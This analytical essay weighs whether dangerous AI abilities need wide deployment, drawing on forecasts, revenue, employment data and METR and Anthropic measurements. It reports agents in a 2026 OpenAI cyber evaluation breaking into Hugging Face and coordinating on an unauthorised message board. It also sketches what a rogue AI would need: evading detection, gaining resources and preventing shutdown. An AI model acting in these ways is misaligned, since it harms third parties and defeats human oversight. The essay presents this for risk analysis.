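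OpenAI's announcement describes the tests and safeguards but not what Astra trained on. Programmers' heavy use of its predecessors may have helped. But a computer can check within seconds whether an attack works, so a laboratory can train most of this skill without customers. Of the five abilities, cyber attack is the strongest evidence against premise 1. It doesn't refute the strong claim outright, because taking over a simulated company is far less harmful than mass death.

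### AI research

Although AI developers already do AI research in-house, Forethought also expects them to have trouble training models to do it. Code is abundant, but records of good research taste are scarce. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising as poorly as it seems to now, developers may have to build training material for most parts of the research process, perhaps by recording their researchers' screens.

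The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the growing use of AI in research and development could account for about 80% of it, a share METR considers uncertain. METR also found that AI still can't make very significant contributions to the key stages of training on its own.

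That use is internal deployment, so a company can speed up its research without waiting for the rest of the economy. METR's finding doesn't show how the models became good enough to help, since Anthropic also sells coding tools to outside programmers and may have learned from their use.

### Persuasion, biology and running organisations

A developer can measure persuasion by paying people to talk to a model and checking whether they change their minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford, reported that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, tested 19 models on about 77,000 participants. Training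 a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and mattered more than making the model larger or telling it about the person it was talking to. Researchers can therefore teach a model a good deal of persuasion using paid volunteers, but winning an election is harder because opponents answer back and voters can stop listening.

Help with biological weapons is harder to score, because a model can answer an expert's questions correctly and still be no use to a beginner in the lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some had AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The AI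 group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model, because so few people finished in either group that it could have missed a real effect, and because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

Any help those models gave came from published biology, not from customers. The missing knowledge is mostly practical, such as how to recognise that a cell culture is going wrong. Wide deployment is an unlikely source of it, since customers such as accounting firms would add nothing. A few laboratories could supply it, or one contractor willing to record its technicians. Each attempt would still take days or weeks, so progress might be slow, but the public would have no particular reason to notice it.

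The ability to run an organisation fits premise 1 best. Reed borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, who says the only way to test whether an AI can run a restaurant is to have it run one. A developer can simulate the restaurant, but the simulated diners will have only the preferences its designers thought of. Laboratories do see parts of the skill. In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR reported the following month that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. That is a lot of coordination for systems with no experience of running anything, but the agents shared one narrow task, whereas a hospital has to satisfy patients, staff and a regulator who want different things.

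### Forethought's route from AI research to other work

These tests measure each ability separately, as if a laboratory had to teach it directly. Forethought thinks AI could instead learn how to learn, then quickly pick up the other abilities. Its argument depends on the second of the three phases it describes, the software intelligence explosion.

The explosion starts at roughly what Forethought calls AI–human parity, when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. In Forethought's rough calculation, the two together amount to ten times the research effort of either alone. If about half of progress comes from effort and half from computing power, software improves about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2) and AI as a whole about twice as fast.

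AI at this stage would still need far more data than people do to learn the same things. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever reads. Forethought expects the automated researchers to work on this weakness, because the reward for fixing it would be large. They could design better training algorithms, improve how models learn within a session, have AI produce practice material from a few real examples, or search for a new approach. Forethought expects some combination of these to let AI learn from as little data as humans do, partly because human brains prove that this is possible.

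The researchers would develop this method on digital tasks such as coding and mathematics. Critics object that skills learned there don't carry over to messy real-world work. Forethought agrees that a trained network's skills don't carry over, but argues that training methods do. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but DeepMind used the same learning program, AlphaZero, to train networks that mastered each game. The Transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, but people now use it to study string theory.

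Developers could also deliberately test whether their methods transfer to other tasks. They might develop a method on coding problems, then try it on the game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and an old government IT system, and keep only the methods that work on all of them. AI would still need some data about each job at the end, but Forethought thinks companies could gather it within months.

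### What Forethought concedes

Forethought makes several concessions about speed. The largest is that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first phase.

The second is the lack of textbooks and code about techniques that AI itself invents, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Models learned about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, so AI might fall back below human level at its own research if it replaced the Transformer with something better. AI could write new teaching material, but that would take time and computing power.

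Data quality would also become harder to improve. Developers now improve it by using people who know more than the model, such as the former bankers OpenAI hired. Once AI surpasses the best people, it will have no one better to copy. Forethought thinks AI could still improve by setting itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

Forethought expects these obstacles to slow each step without stopping the acceleration. In its example, going from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI takes six months instead of four, and going from there to superintelligence takes a month and a half instead of one month, so the second step is still much shorter than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

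Forethought describes another shortage of computing power that could stop a software intelligence explosion altogether. Some improvements work only when developers also train on more compute, which by definition hardly grows during such an explosion. Forecasters use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If algorithms improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, an estimated r of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, and progress would slow.

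### Judging a learning method without the world

Reed argued in May, four months before Forethought's essay, that designers need a wide range of real problems to find a good learning method. The point applies directly to this plan. Automated researchers with only the laboratory's own problems might perfect a method that learns coding puzzles quickly and discover its faults only when it was used in a factory.

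Forethought's examples don't fully answer this. AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, but each game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the program could play itself at enormous speed. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by Transformer, credits this self-play for AlphaZero's mastery of chess in four hours. The neural network design also called the Transformer spread to images and sound, where huge datasets already existed. Both cases show a method working in a new field with plenty of data. Forethought needs stronger evidence, that a method which learns from little data in one field will also do so in another. Human learning is the best evidence for that, but it is a single case, and life on the savanna trained humans in bargaining, deception, toolmaking and raising children as well as hunting.

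A reader's comment under Forethought's newsletter argues that research taste depends on learning quickly from a few results, since a moving frontier never provides many. If so, AI may need human-level sample efficiency before its research can accelerate at all, and couldn't rely on the acceleration to produce it. Forethought's partial answer is that people would keep doing the parts of research with little data for a while, and that AI could work around the gaps by checking constantly.

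Reed's objection has a weakness too, because it holds only if the laboratory has no varied real problems, which seems unlikely. A large AI developer has its own accounts, contracts, buildings and staff disputes, and it can pay for access to a factory or a clinic. Researchers also already check whether a method generalises by holding back some fields as a test, as Forethought proposes. Reed shows that designers would need some contact with the world to choose a good method, but not that they would need millions of customers.

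Forethought is probably right that a developer could find a better learning method without wide deployment, but it is too confident that the method would work nearly everywhere on the first attempt. Researchers could narrow the dispute by developing a method entirely on software tasks, then giving it, unchanged, as much data as a human trainee gets in an unrelated job. If the resulting system matched a competent trainee across several such jobs, that would seriously weaken Reed's case.

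### Steady progress for researchers, sudden progress for others

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) suggests that AI could improve steadily at AI research and then abruptly at other work, even without a breakthrough in learning. Every serious AI company is already trying to automate AI research, so the easy gains there have probably been made, and progress should be fairly steady. Other work gets attention only when it raises money. Once AI research is largely automated, companies could turn to the neglected fields and quickly improve AI's abilities there. The essay predicts a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential at tasks unrelated to AI research. Teachers and novelists would then see AI improve at their work more abruptly than programmers had.

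METR found that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed, which suggests that even AI research may not advance very steadily. The point about neglect is more persuasive, though companies neglect some dangerous abilities more than others. Forethought lists cyber security, along with mathematics and software engineering, among the skills that carry over well to AI research. Companies therefore have a reason to train hacking-related skills early, even if they don't want a model that can hack. They have much less reason to train practical biology or large-scale political persuasion. Poor scores in those fields may reflect a lack of effort, and could rise quickly once somebody tries to improve them.

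### How many skills a catastrophe needs

Reed's argument is about superintelligence in every field, but a catastrophe may not require it, because human attackers can supply the skills that their AI system lacks. Suppose a small group has money, a laboratory and a skilled technician, but nobody who knows how to make a virus spread more easily. The AI has to help only with that step, even if it couldn't run the laboratory. Similarly, criminals who already know how to launder a ransom need AI only to break into the victim's computers.

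An AI acting against everyone's wishes would also have to avoid detection, obtain money and computers, and keep people from switching those computers off. Hacking and persuasion would help with much of this, and people it had paid or deceived could do some of the rest. To survive without people, it would have to run power stations, mines and chip factories, and an AI that could do that would be close to competent at most jobs. Reed's argument is strongest for this last requirement and weaker for the earlier ones, since an AI could do lasting damage while still depending on human workers.

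The strong claim that no catastrophic ability can come without wide deployment is therefore a poor basis for safety planning. The cyber results remove much of the reason for believing it, and the biology case suggests that a handful of sites could supply what ordinary customers can't. The evidence does not disprove the claim, because nobody has shown publicly that an AI system has a catastrophic ability.

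The weak claim is more plausible. AI probably needs records of real work to become competent at most jobs, though how much deployment that takes depends on sample efficiency. Today's methods might require years of use in each industry, while the method Forethought predicts might require a few months of recordings.

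## How slow deployment-bound progress would be

Premise 2 is that wide deployment takes years. If AI has to learn most jobs from records of real work, developers must repeatedly sell a system, collect records of the work it does for customers, and train a better version on those records. The pace of progress depends on how long each cycle takes, how many cycles a job requires, and whether cycles at different firms can run at the same time.

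### One turn of the loop

Suppose the developer of the tile importer's AI bookkeeper wants to improve it using the importer's records. The developer has to complete six steps. The durations in this table are invented.

| Step | What mainly sets its length | At the tile importer |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | Budgets, trust in the product | 3 months, once |
| Integrate | Old software, staff habits | 4 months, once |
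| Gain permission to record | Contracts, privacy law, fear of helping rivals | 2 months, once |
| Collect outcomes | How soon anyone can tell good work from bad | 1 month, every turn |
| Retrain | Computing power, the developer's schedule | 1 month, every turn |
| Redeploy | Safety tests, staff adjusting to the new version | 1 month, every turn |

The first turn takes a year, but later turns take three months each because the developer doesn't have to win the customer again. The developer completes nine turns in three years. This assumes a month is long enough to see whether the bookkeeper did well. If the developer has to wait for the annual audit, the first turn takes 23 months and each later one 14, so it completes only one in three years.

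The wait for outcomes varies most from job to job. A programmer's tests give a result in seconds, while a drug developer may wait years to learn whether a decision was right. According to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, METR and others have observed that the density of feedback seems to be the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. Retraining can be quick, as Cursor's daily updates show. Redeployment can be slower than it looks, because users have to get used to a model that behaves differently. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls this "a whole new switching cost", according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

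Selling the bookkeeper to a thousand importers would give the developer a thousand times as much data per turn, but it wouldn't make each turn shorter. The extra data would help a lot if the system mainly lacks examples, but less if the developer has to see how one version performs before designing the next.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case that progress would be slow. They distinguish four stages: invention of AI methods, innovation (turning methods into products), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product), and diffusion (the product's spread through society). They expect the later stages to take decades, however fast invention goes.

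Safety is one reason deployment is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as how risky they are to insure. Most still run on decades-old statistical methods, because the behaviour of complex models is hard to check in advance. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

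Organisations also change slowly. Factories got little out of electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until their owners rearranged the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. An accounting firm doesn't have to rebuild its offices to use AI, so the comparison probably overstates the delay for office work. The firm would still have to decide who checks the system's entries and what work its junior staff should do.

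Self-driving cars are the clearest example of how field trials can set the pace of learning. Better software lets a company drive in more realistic conditions, the driving produces better data, and the data improve the software. AlphaZero improved through a similar loop in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because a crash can kill someone, so a company can expand each round of trials only a little beyond the last.

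An example with invented numbers shows why safety requirements slow progress so much. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% sure that serious failures happen on fewer than one trip in a million. By the statistical "rule of three", the company then needs about three million trips without a serious failure. A fleet of 100 cars making 20 trips a day each would take about four years, and a fleet of 1,000 would take five months. But the regulator may refuse to allow 1,000 cars until the first 100 have proved safe. And if the company changes the software substantially, it may have to start counting again.

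Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits in less dangerous work. Much of what an organisation knows is not in writing, so AI may have to learn it separately in each sector and sometimes in each firm. Privacy concerns and data protection rules limit the pooling of this knowledge. In new areas of social science, AI would have to experiment on people or institutions, and societies won't allow such experiments to expand quickly.

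These are good reasons to expect slow progress in hospitals and on roads. They are less reassuring about AI as a whole, because the authors assume that harm also waits for deployment. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, says that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, and that this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

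### The most eager adopters

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Their deepest disagreement is about AI improving itself, which the group expects to begin within two to ten years. The group also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive ones set the pace of its spread. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for sepsis, but one study had found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. Other studies found that use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and that 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

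Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This doesn't conflict with the earlier figures, since a doctor who asks one question a week counts as a user. Both sets of figures are old, and usage has certainly grown since.

How much informal use speeds up deployment-bound progress depends on what the developer learns from it. A doctor who opens a chatbot on her own doesn't have to wait for a sale or an integration, so adoption can be very fast. But she rarely reports back on whether the patient recovered, so the developer sees many questions and few outcomes. Informal use could therefore spread AI through a profession in a year without teaching the developer much about the profession. The AI Futures Project replies that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and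 asks how efficient a learner would have to be to extract something useful from them.

It answers the self-driving case in the same way. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades reflect the poor sample efficiency of today's AI and not a limit set by the world. The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly humans learn, because teenagers already have sixteen years of experience with moving objects and other people's intentions. It is still a fair objection to treating the two decades as a constant. Better sample efficiency would shorten the time spent collecting training data, but not the time spent collecting the data regulators need to trust the system.

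### Erdil's twenty years

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimates when AI will be able to do all remote work, meaning every job that people can do from home. He bases the estimate on how quickly AI is spreading, although this milestone is much later than wide deployment.

He first estimates the revenue that such an AI industry would earn. American workers receive about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, so he multiplies by four to get $30 trillion, then cuts this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then extrapolates Nvidia's revenue to that threshold, since Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone building AI.

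If the revenue keeps growing exponentially, it will reach the threshold in seven or eight years. But when Erdil wrote, growth had been linear since early 2023, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace the threshold is centuries away. He thinks the actual path will fall between these two. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom crash. He therefore assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave about a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

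Most of the total time comes from the slowdown. If the first doubling takes d years and each later one takes 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as long as the one before, then n doublings take d × (1.43ⁿ − 1)/0.43 years. If the first doubling takes one year, seven doublings take about 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant pace.

### The same sums with 2026 revenue

NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025, up 62% from $35.1 billion a year earlier. Revenue for the same quarter of 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103%, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Growth sped up as revenue more than doubled, the opposite of what Erdil assumed. The straight line would have put annualised revenue (a quarter's revenue times four) at about $300 billion by October 2026, but the actual figure was about $463 billion.

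Companies buy Nvidia's hardware for the AI work they expect, so its sales may run ahead of the work AI actually does. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reported that about 93% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centres, and just over half of its total revenue came from the largest cloud companies. If those companies have overestimated demand, Nvidia's revenue could fall without any change in what AI can do.

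AI developers' revenue tracks actual use more closely. You and Bye (2026) calculated in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annual run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a year) tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's run rate reached about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion in September. Investors had estimated $70 billion by applying Anthropic's way of counting (Business Today, *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, 2026). Because the companies count revenue differently, adding their figures gives only a rough total.

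The table applies Erdil's threshold and his 30% slowdown to these figures, assuming that Nvidia's revenue initially doubles once a year and the developers' combined revenue twice a year.

| Starting point | Annualised revenue | Doublings to $20 trillion | Years at a constant pace | Years with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, October 2024 | $140 billion | 7.2 | 7 | 28 |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | $463 billion | 5.4 | 5 | 14 |
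| OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026 | $131 billion | 7.3 | 4 | 14 |

The first row is later than Erdil's own median because the result is sensitive to the starting pace. If the first doubling took nine months, the result would be about 21 years. Two years of fast growth have moved the slowdown forecast from about 2052 to about 2040, so no date in the table is very reliable.

There are also signs of the slowdown. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue run rate had reached $47 billion, after several months of growth at a pace that would multiply it 85-fold in a year. Wiblin pointed out that this trend would have carried it past world output in early 2028. From May to October the pace fell to between three- and fourfold a year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) put third-quarter growth at 45%, evidently over the previous quarter. Anthropic warns in its filing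 that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (2026).

Another of Erdil's inputs has held up less well. He noted that AI earned only about $10,000 a year per H100 (a standard Nvidia chip), which had stayed flat since ChatGPT's release, and he saw no reason for it to rise before broad automation. Wiblin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has been growing faster than the world's AI computing power, which is roughly tripling each year. The price of renting an H100 also rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, even though the chip dates from 2022. Both facts suggest that each chip is doing more valuable work.

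Erdil also argued that AI would need about as much computing power as the brains it replaces. He estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which makes about 10²⁵ for all human brains together. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips had a total capacity of about 4 × 10²¹, roughly 2,500 times less. If that capacity tripled every year, it would close the gap in about seven years. That pace will be hard to keep up because the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year, as Wiblin notes.

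The threshold may be too high. It assumes that AI earns what the workers earned, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that competition usually pushes the price of an automated task far below the old wage. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of the wages, the threshold would be only $2 trillion, and Nvidia's revenue is already just over two doublings away from that.

Erdil has apparently not published a new median since April 2025. His median had already fallen a long way since 2023, when he gave 40 years for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs in *AI Timelines*, a dialogue with Ajeya Cotra and Kokotajlo. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasts by well-known researchers, and everyone on its list who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Given the revenue figures, 20 years now looks too long as a central estimate,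 unless the slowdown is much sharper than Erdil assumed. The figures are weaker evidence of whether AI can do whole jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict that, including one that hundreds of experts helped build from realistic tasks.

### Three hundred years of experience in four months

A trend in revenue can't capture a change in how AI learns, such as the human-level sample efficiency that Forethought expects after a software intelligence explosion. Gathering enough data for such a learner would be easy if everybody cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would capture about 333 years of work. Every occupation could be recorded at once, which would take five million volunteers if there are 5,000 distinct jobs.

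Three centuries is about eight full careers. That is plenty for a learner as efficient as a person but very little for today's models, so the estimate depends on the new learning method working in real jobs.

Recording many people at once also produces many short stretches of work and no long ones. Recordings of a thousand bookkeepers from February to May would show every kind of monthly entry, but not whether those entries survived the next audit. If a tunnel takes six years to build, four months of recording at many sites would capture every stage, but no site would show how an early decision turned out. Old files could supply some of the missing outcomes, and firms that keep good ones could shorten the wait a great deal. Forethought accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the one person in that role.

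Forethought guesses that, even with such delays, AI in competitive industries would learn to automate most work within a year of the intelligence explosion. If people saw the first credible sign only when AI began spreading through these industries, they would have about as much time as in the illustrative 12-month case, where the law arrived nine months late.

In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker calls the diffusion of AI so far "extraordinarily fast" and says the expected roadblocks don't seem to exist in practice. The revenue figures support this, but the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic is still only about 0.7% of Erdil's $20 trillion. A year of diffusion at Forethought's speed would be unprecedented, and Forethought expects it only after AI has become far more capable than it is now.

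### Firms that keep their records

The main obstacle to the fast case is that firms may refuse to share their data. A company's records often hold what makes it better than its rivals, and a developer could sell those rivals an AI trained on them. Forethought says the winning pitch to business customers today is a promise never to train on their data. If that stays true, a developer could sell to half the economy and learn very little from those deployments.

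Forethought first suggests that AI developers could pay companies for their records. An AI trained on a company's records, perhaps along with those of similar companies, could be worth far more across the economy than the company could earn alone. The developer could therefore pay more than the company's expected future profits, perhaps using its own shares, and still gain. But some chief executives want to keep running their businesses, and others would hold out for a larger part of the gains. Payment works best where many firms have similar records, because the developer can go to another firm if one refuses. A chip manufacturer with a process that nobody else has mastered can demand a very high price or refuse to sell.

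Forethought finds a different arrangement more convincing, in which the developer trains a version of the AI on one company's data and agrees that it will work only for that company. Microsoft already sells tools for training models on a firm's own data, so this needs no new kind of contract. It still requires the firm to trust the developer, and employees may resist recording the work that would replace them. The larger drawback is that what the AI learns at one firm isn't shared with others. The tile importer gets a better bookkeeper, but the next importer's system has to learn about freight deductions from scratch. Exclusive deals could therefore quickly automate jobs inside individual firms without making the developer's general model much better at those jobs.

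A developer might also offer a discount to customers who let it train on their records. If the tile importer pays $2,000 a month, a 30% discount is worth $7,200 a year, and a firm with no sensitive records would probably take it. A hedge fund wouldn't give up its trading records for a discount of that size. Discounts would therefore bring in a lot of ordinary bookkeeping and customer service data but very little of the rarest expertise, so AI would become competent at common jobs first.

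Developers don't need permission to train on real work if simulated work is good enough. Mechanize, where Erdil now works, builds training environments mainly for software engineering for now, but it aims to enable the automation of all valuable work. If it succeeded, developers could train AI without first selling it, integrating it and getting permission, and Erdil's 2025 forecast would look much too slow.

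Competition is the strongest reason to think that refusals won't last. Forethought argues that once one company in an industry has adopted AI, the others will find it very hard to hold out. This seems right for freight brokers or online retailers, where a rival with lower costs takes customers within months. The argument is much weaker for public hospitals, schools and tax offices, which don't lose their users to a faster competitor, and for electricity grids, where a regulator decides what may run. A state that controls its large firms could also order them to share their records without paying for them. So wide deployment could take one year in some industries and twenty in others, and any warning time that depends on slow deployment would be shortest in the most competitive industries.

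## What outsiders would see

Slow deployment gives people a usable warning only if they can interpret its effects. Premise 3, that people outside the AI companies can see these effects, is clearly true in part. Companies report revenue, pollsters count users, some people lose work, customers complain, and occasionally something goes badly wrong. But most of these are signs of how much AI is disrupting ordinary work. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe needs to know whether a system can do a particular dangerous thing, and either can change without much change in the other.

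### Signs that come with customers

Revenue shows what customers will pay for. If ten thousand firms like the tile importer buy an AI bookkeeper, the developer's revenue rises, but that doesn't show whether the same model could break into a bank. Revenue especially understates dangerous skills, because developers try not to sell them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with tight limits on cyber work, so the ability that most worried the company probably earns it very little. Adoption figures have a similar flaw, because a weak free chatbot can have far more users than a powerful system that only a few laboratories can afford.

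Complaints mostly concern failures. The importer's controller complains when the system misreads a Harlow payment and stops once it reads them correctly, so complaints may well fall as a system becomes more capable. A complaint that a system did something nobody authorised would be far more useful, but the customer has to notice first. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI and released six, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Those reports still depend on what the developer notices and chooses to publish.

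Incidents are the best evidence of the five because they show directly what an AI can do. But wide deployment isn't needed to produce one. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a public sign of dangerous ability, and it came from a test inside OpenAI rather than from customers' use of a product.

### The missing junior staff

Job losses are the sign that Erdil and Barnett rely on most in their essay for Epoch AI. The best current data come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these data to track 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

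The study found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and it rose by about 4% even in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups while growing by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. It opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and base pay hardly changed.

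When the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reports. Firms hire less when borrowing is expensive, and rates had risen steeply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. It also persists when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs, or adjust for remote work. Employment fell where people use AI to do a task for them and held steady or grew where people use it as an aid, which we wouldn't expect if interest rates were the cause.

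Other objections are stronger. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires. This could mean that graduates face a bad market for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI is good at what a degree teaches. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) presents its results as descriptive patterns, not causal estimates. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK, which makes it less likely that the gap is purely a quirk of the ADP sample.

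AI probably explains some of the gap, but the gap is much less noticeable than the disruption Erdil and Barnett expect. Nobody documented it until nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and economists needed millions of payroll records to detect it. We can also learn little about danger from it. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge people have already written down, which fits Reed's account of where AI learns easily.

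### Why economic signs lag

Suppose an AI system becomes able to do all the work of a firm's 100 bookkeepers on 1 January, but the firm doesn't believe it until March. The firm then stops replacing bookkeepers who leave, which 15% do in a normal year. By the following March it employs 85. An economist who sees the payroll data a few months later finds a modest fall in one occupation, about a year and a half after the AI became able to do the work. These figures are invented, but the mechanism matches the Stanford finding that firms have adjusted through hiring rather than dismissals.

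National averages dilute the signal further. If bookkeepers make up 1% of the workforce, a 15% fall in their number lowers total employment by 0.15%, which normal variation would hide. The problem is worse for dangerous skills, which may not match any occupation. For example, payroll data has no category for designing pathogens for terrorists.

Reed could answer that economic signs need not lag behind AI's abilities if those abilities depend on deployment. That is right for skills that AI learns through use, so the lag matters most for skills that developers can train in-house, such as cyber attack.

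### METR's ceiling

Public tests measure ability more directly. The best known is METR's time horizon measure. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom* describes how a chart from this nonprofit of about 30 people became an obsession among researchers and investors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It then gives each AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

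One simple form of such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To locate h, METR needs tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) had 228 tasks in its January suite, and only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer. Take β as 1, and suppose all 31 take exactly eight hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon would be expected to solve about 21 of them, and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 25. Four tasks separate a model from one that is twice as capable by this measure, so a few lucky runs or one faulty group of tasks could hide the difference or invent it.

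This has already happened to real models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' results, some by as much as 20%, but had barely affected older models (METR, 2026). It put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours and warns that any figure above 16 is unreliable with its current tasks. A reader of the chart can tell that Mythos Preview is very capable, but not whether its successors are slightly better or ten times better.

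The horizon also covers only some kinds of work. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse when people judge the whole result. But the choice of tasks is an advantage for judging danger, because a long horizon on software and cybersecurity work is much better evidence about hacking than anything in the employment data. However, horizons grew beyond the range METR's tasks could measure just as this evidence became most important. METR can add harder tasks, but someone has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes a person.

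METR also publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public, so readers learn what it can do after its developer has decided to sell it.

### What Anthropic reports about its own research

Developers know much more. In September 2026 Anthropic tried to share some of this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which presents a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the levels that matter most. At AL3 AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

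Anthropic estimated that 26% of its AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The estimate relies on internal records such as Slack messages and documents, so outsiders can't repeat it. The share of work at each level also doesn't show how much research has sped up. Research may hardly speed up if the quarter of tasks Claude leads are the easy ones, but automating a few more could speed it up enormously if the remaining tasks are holding everything else back.

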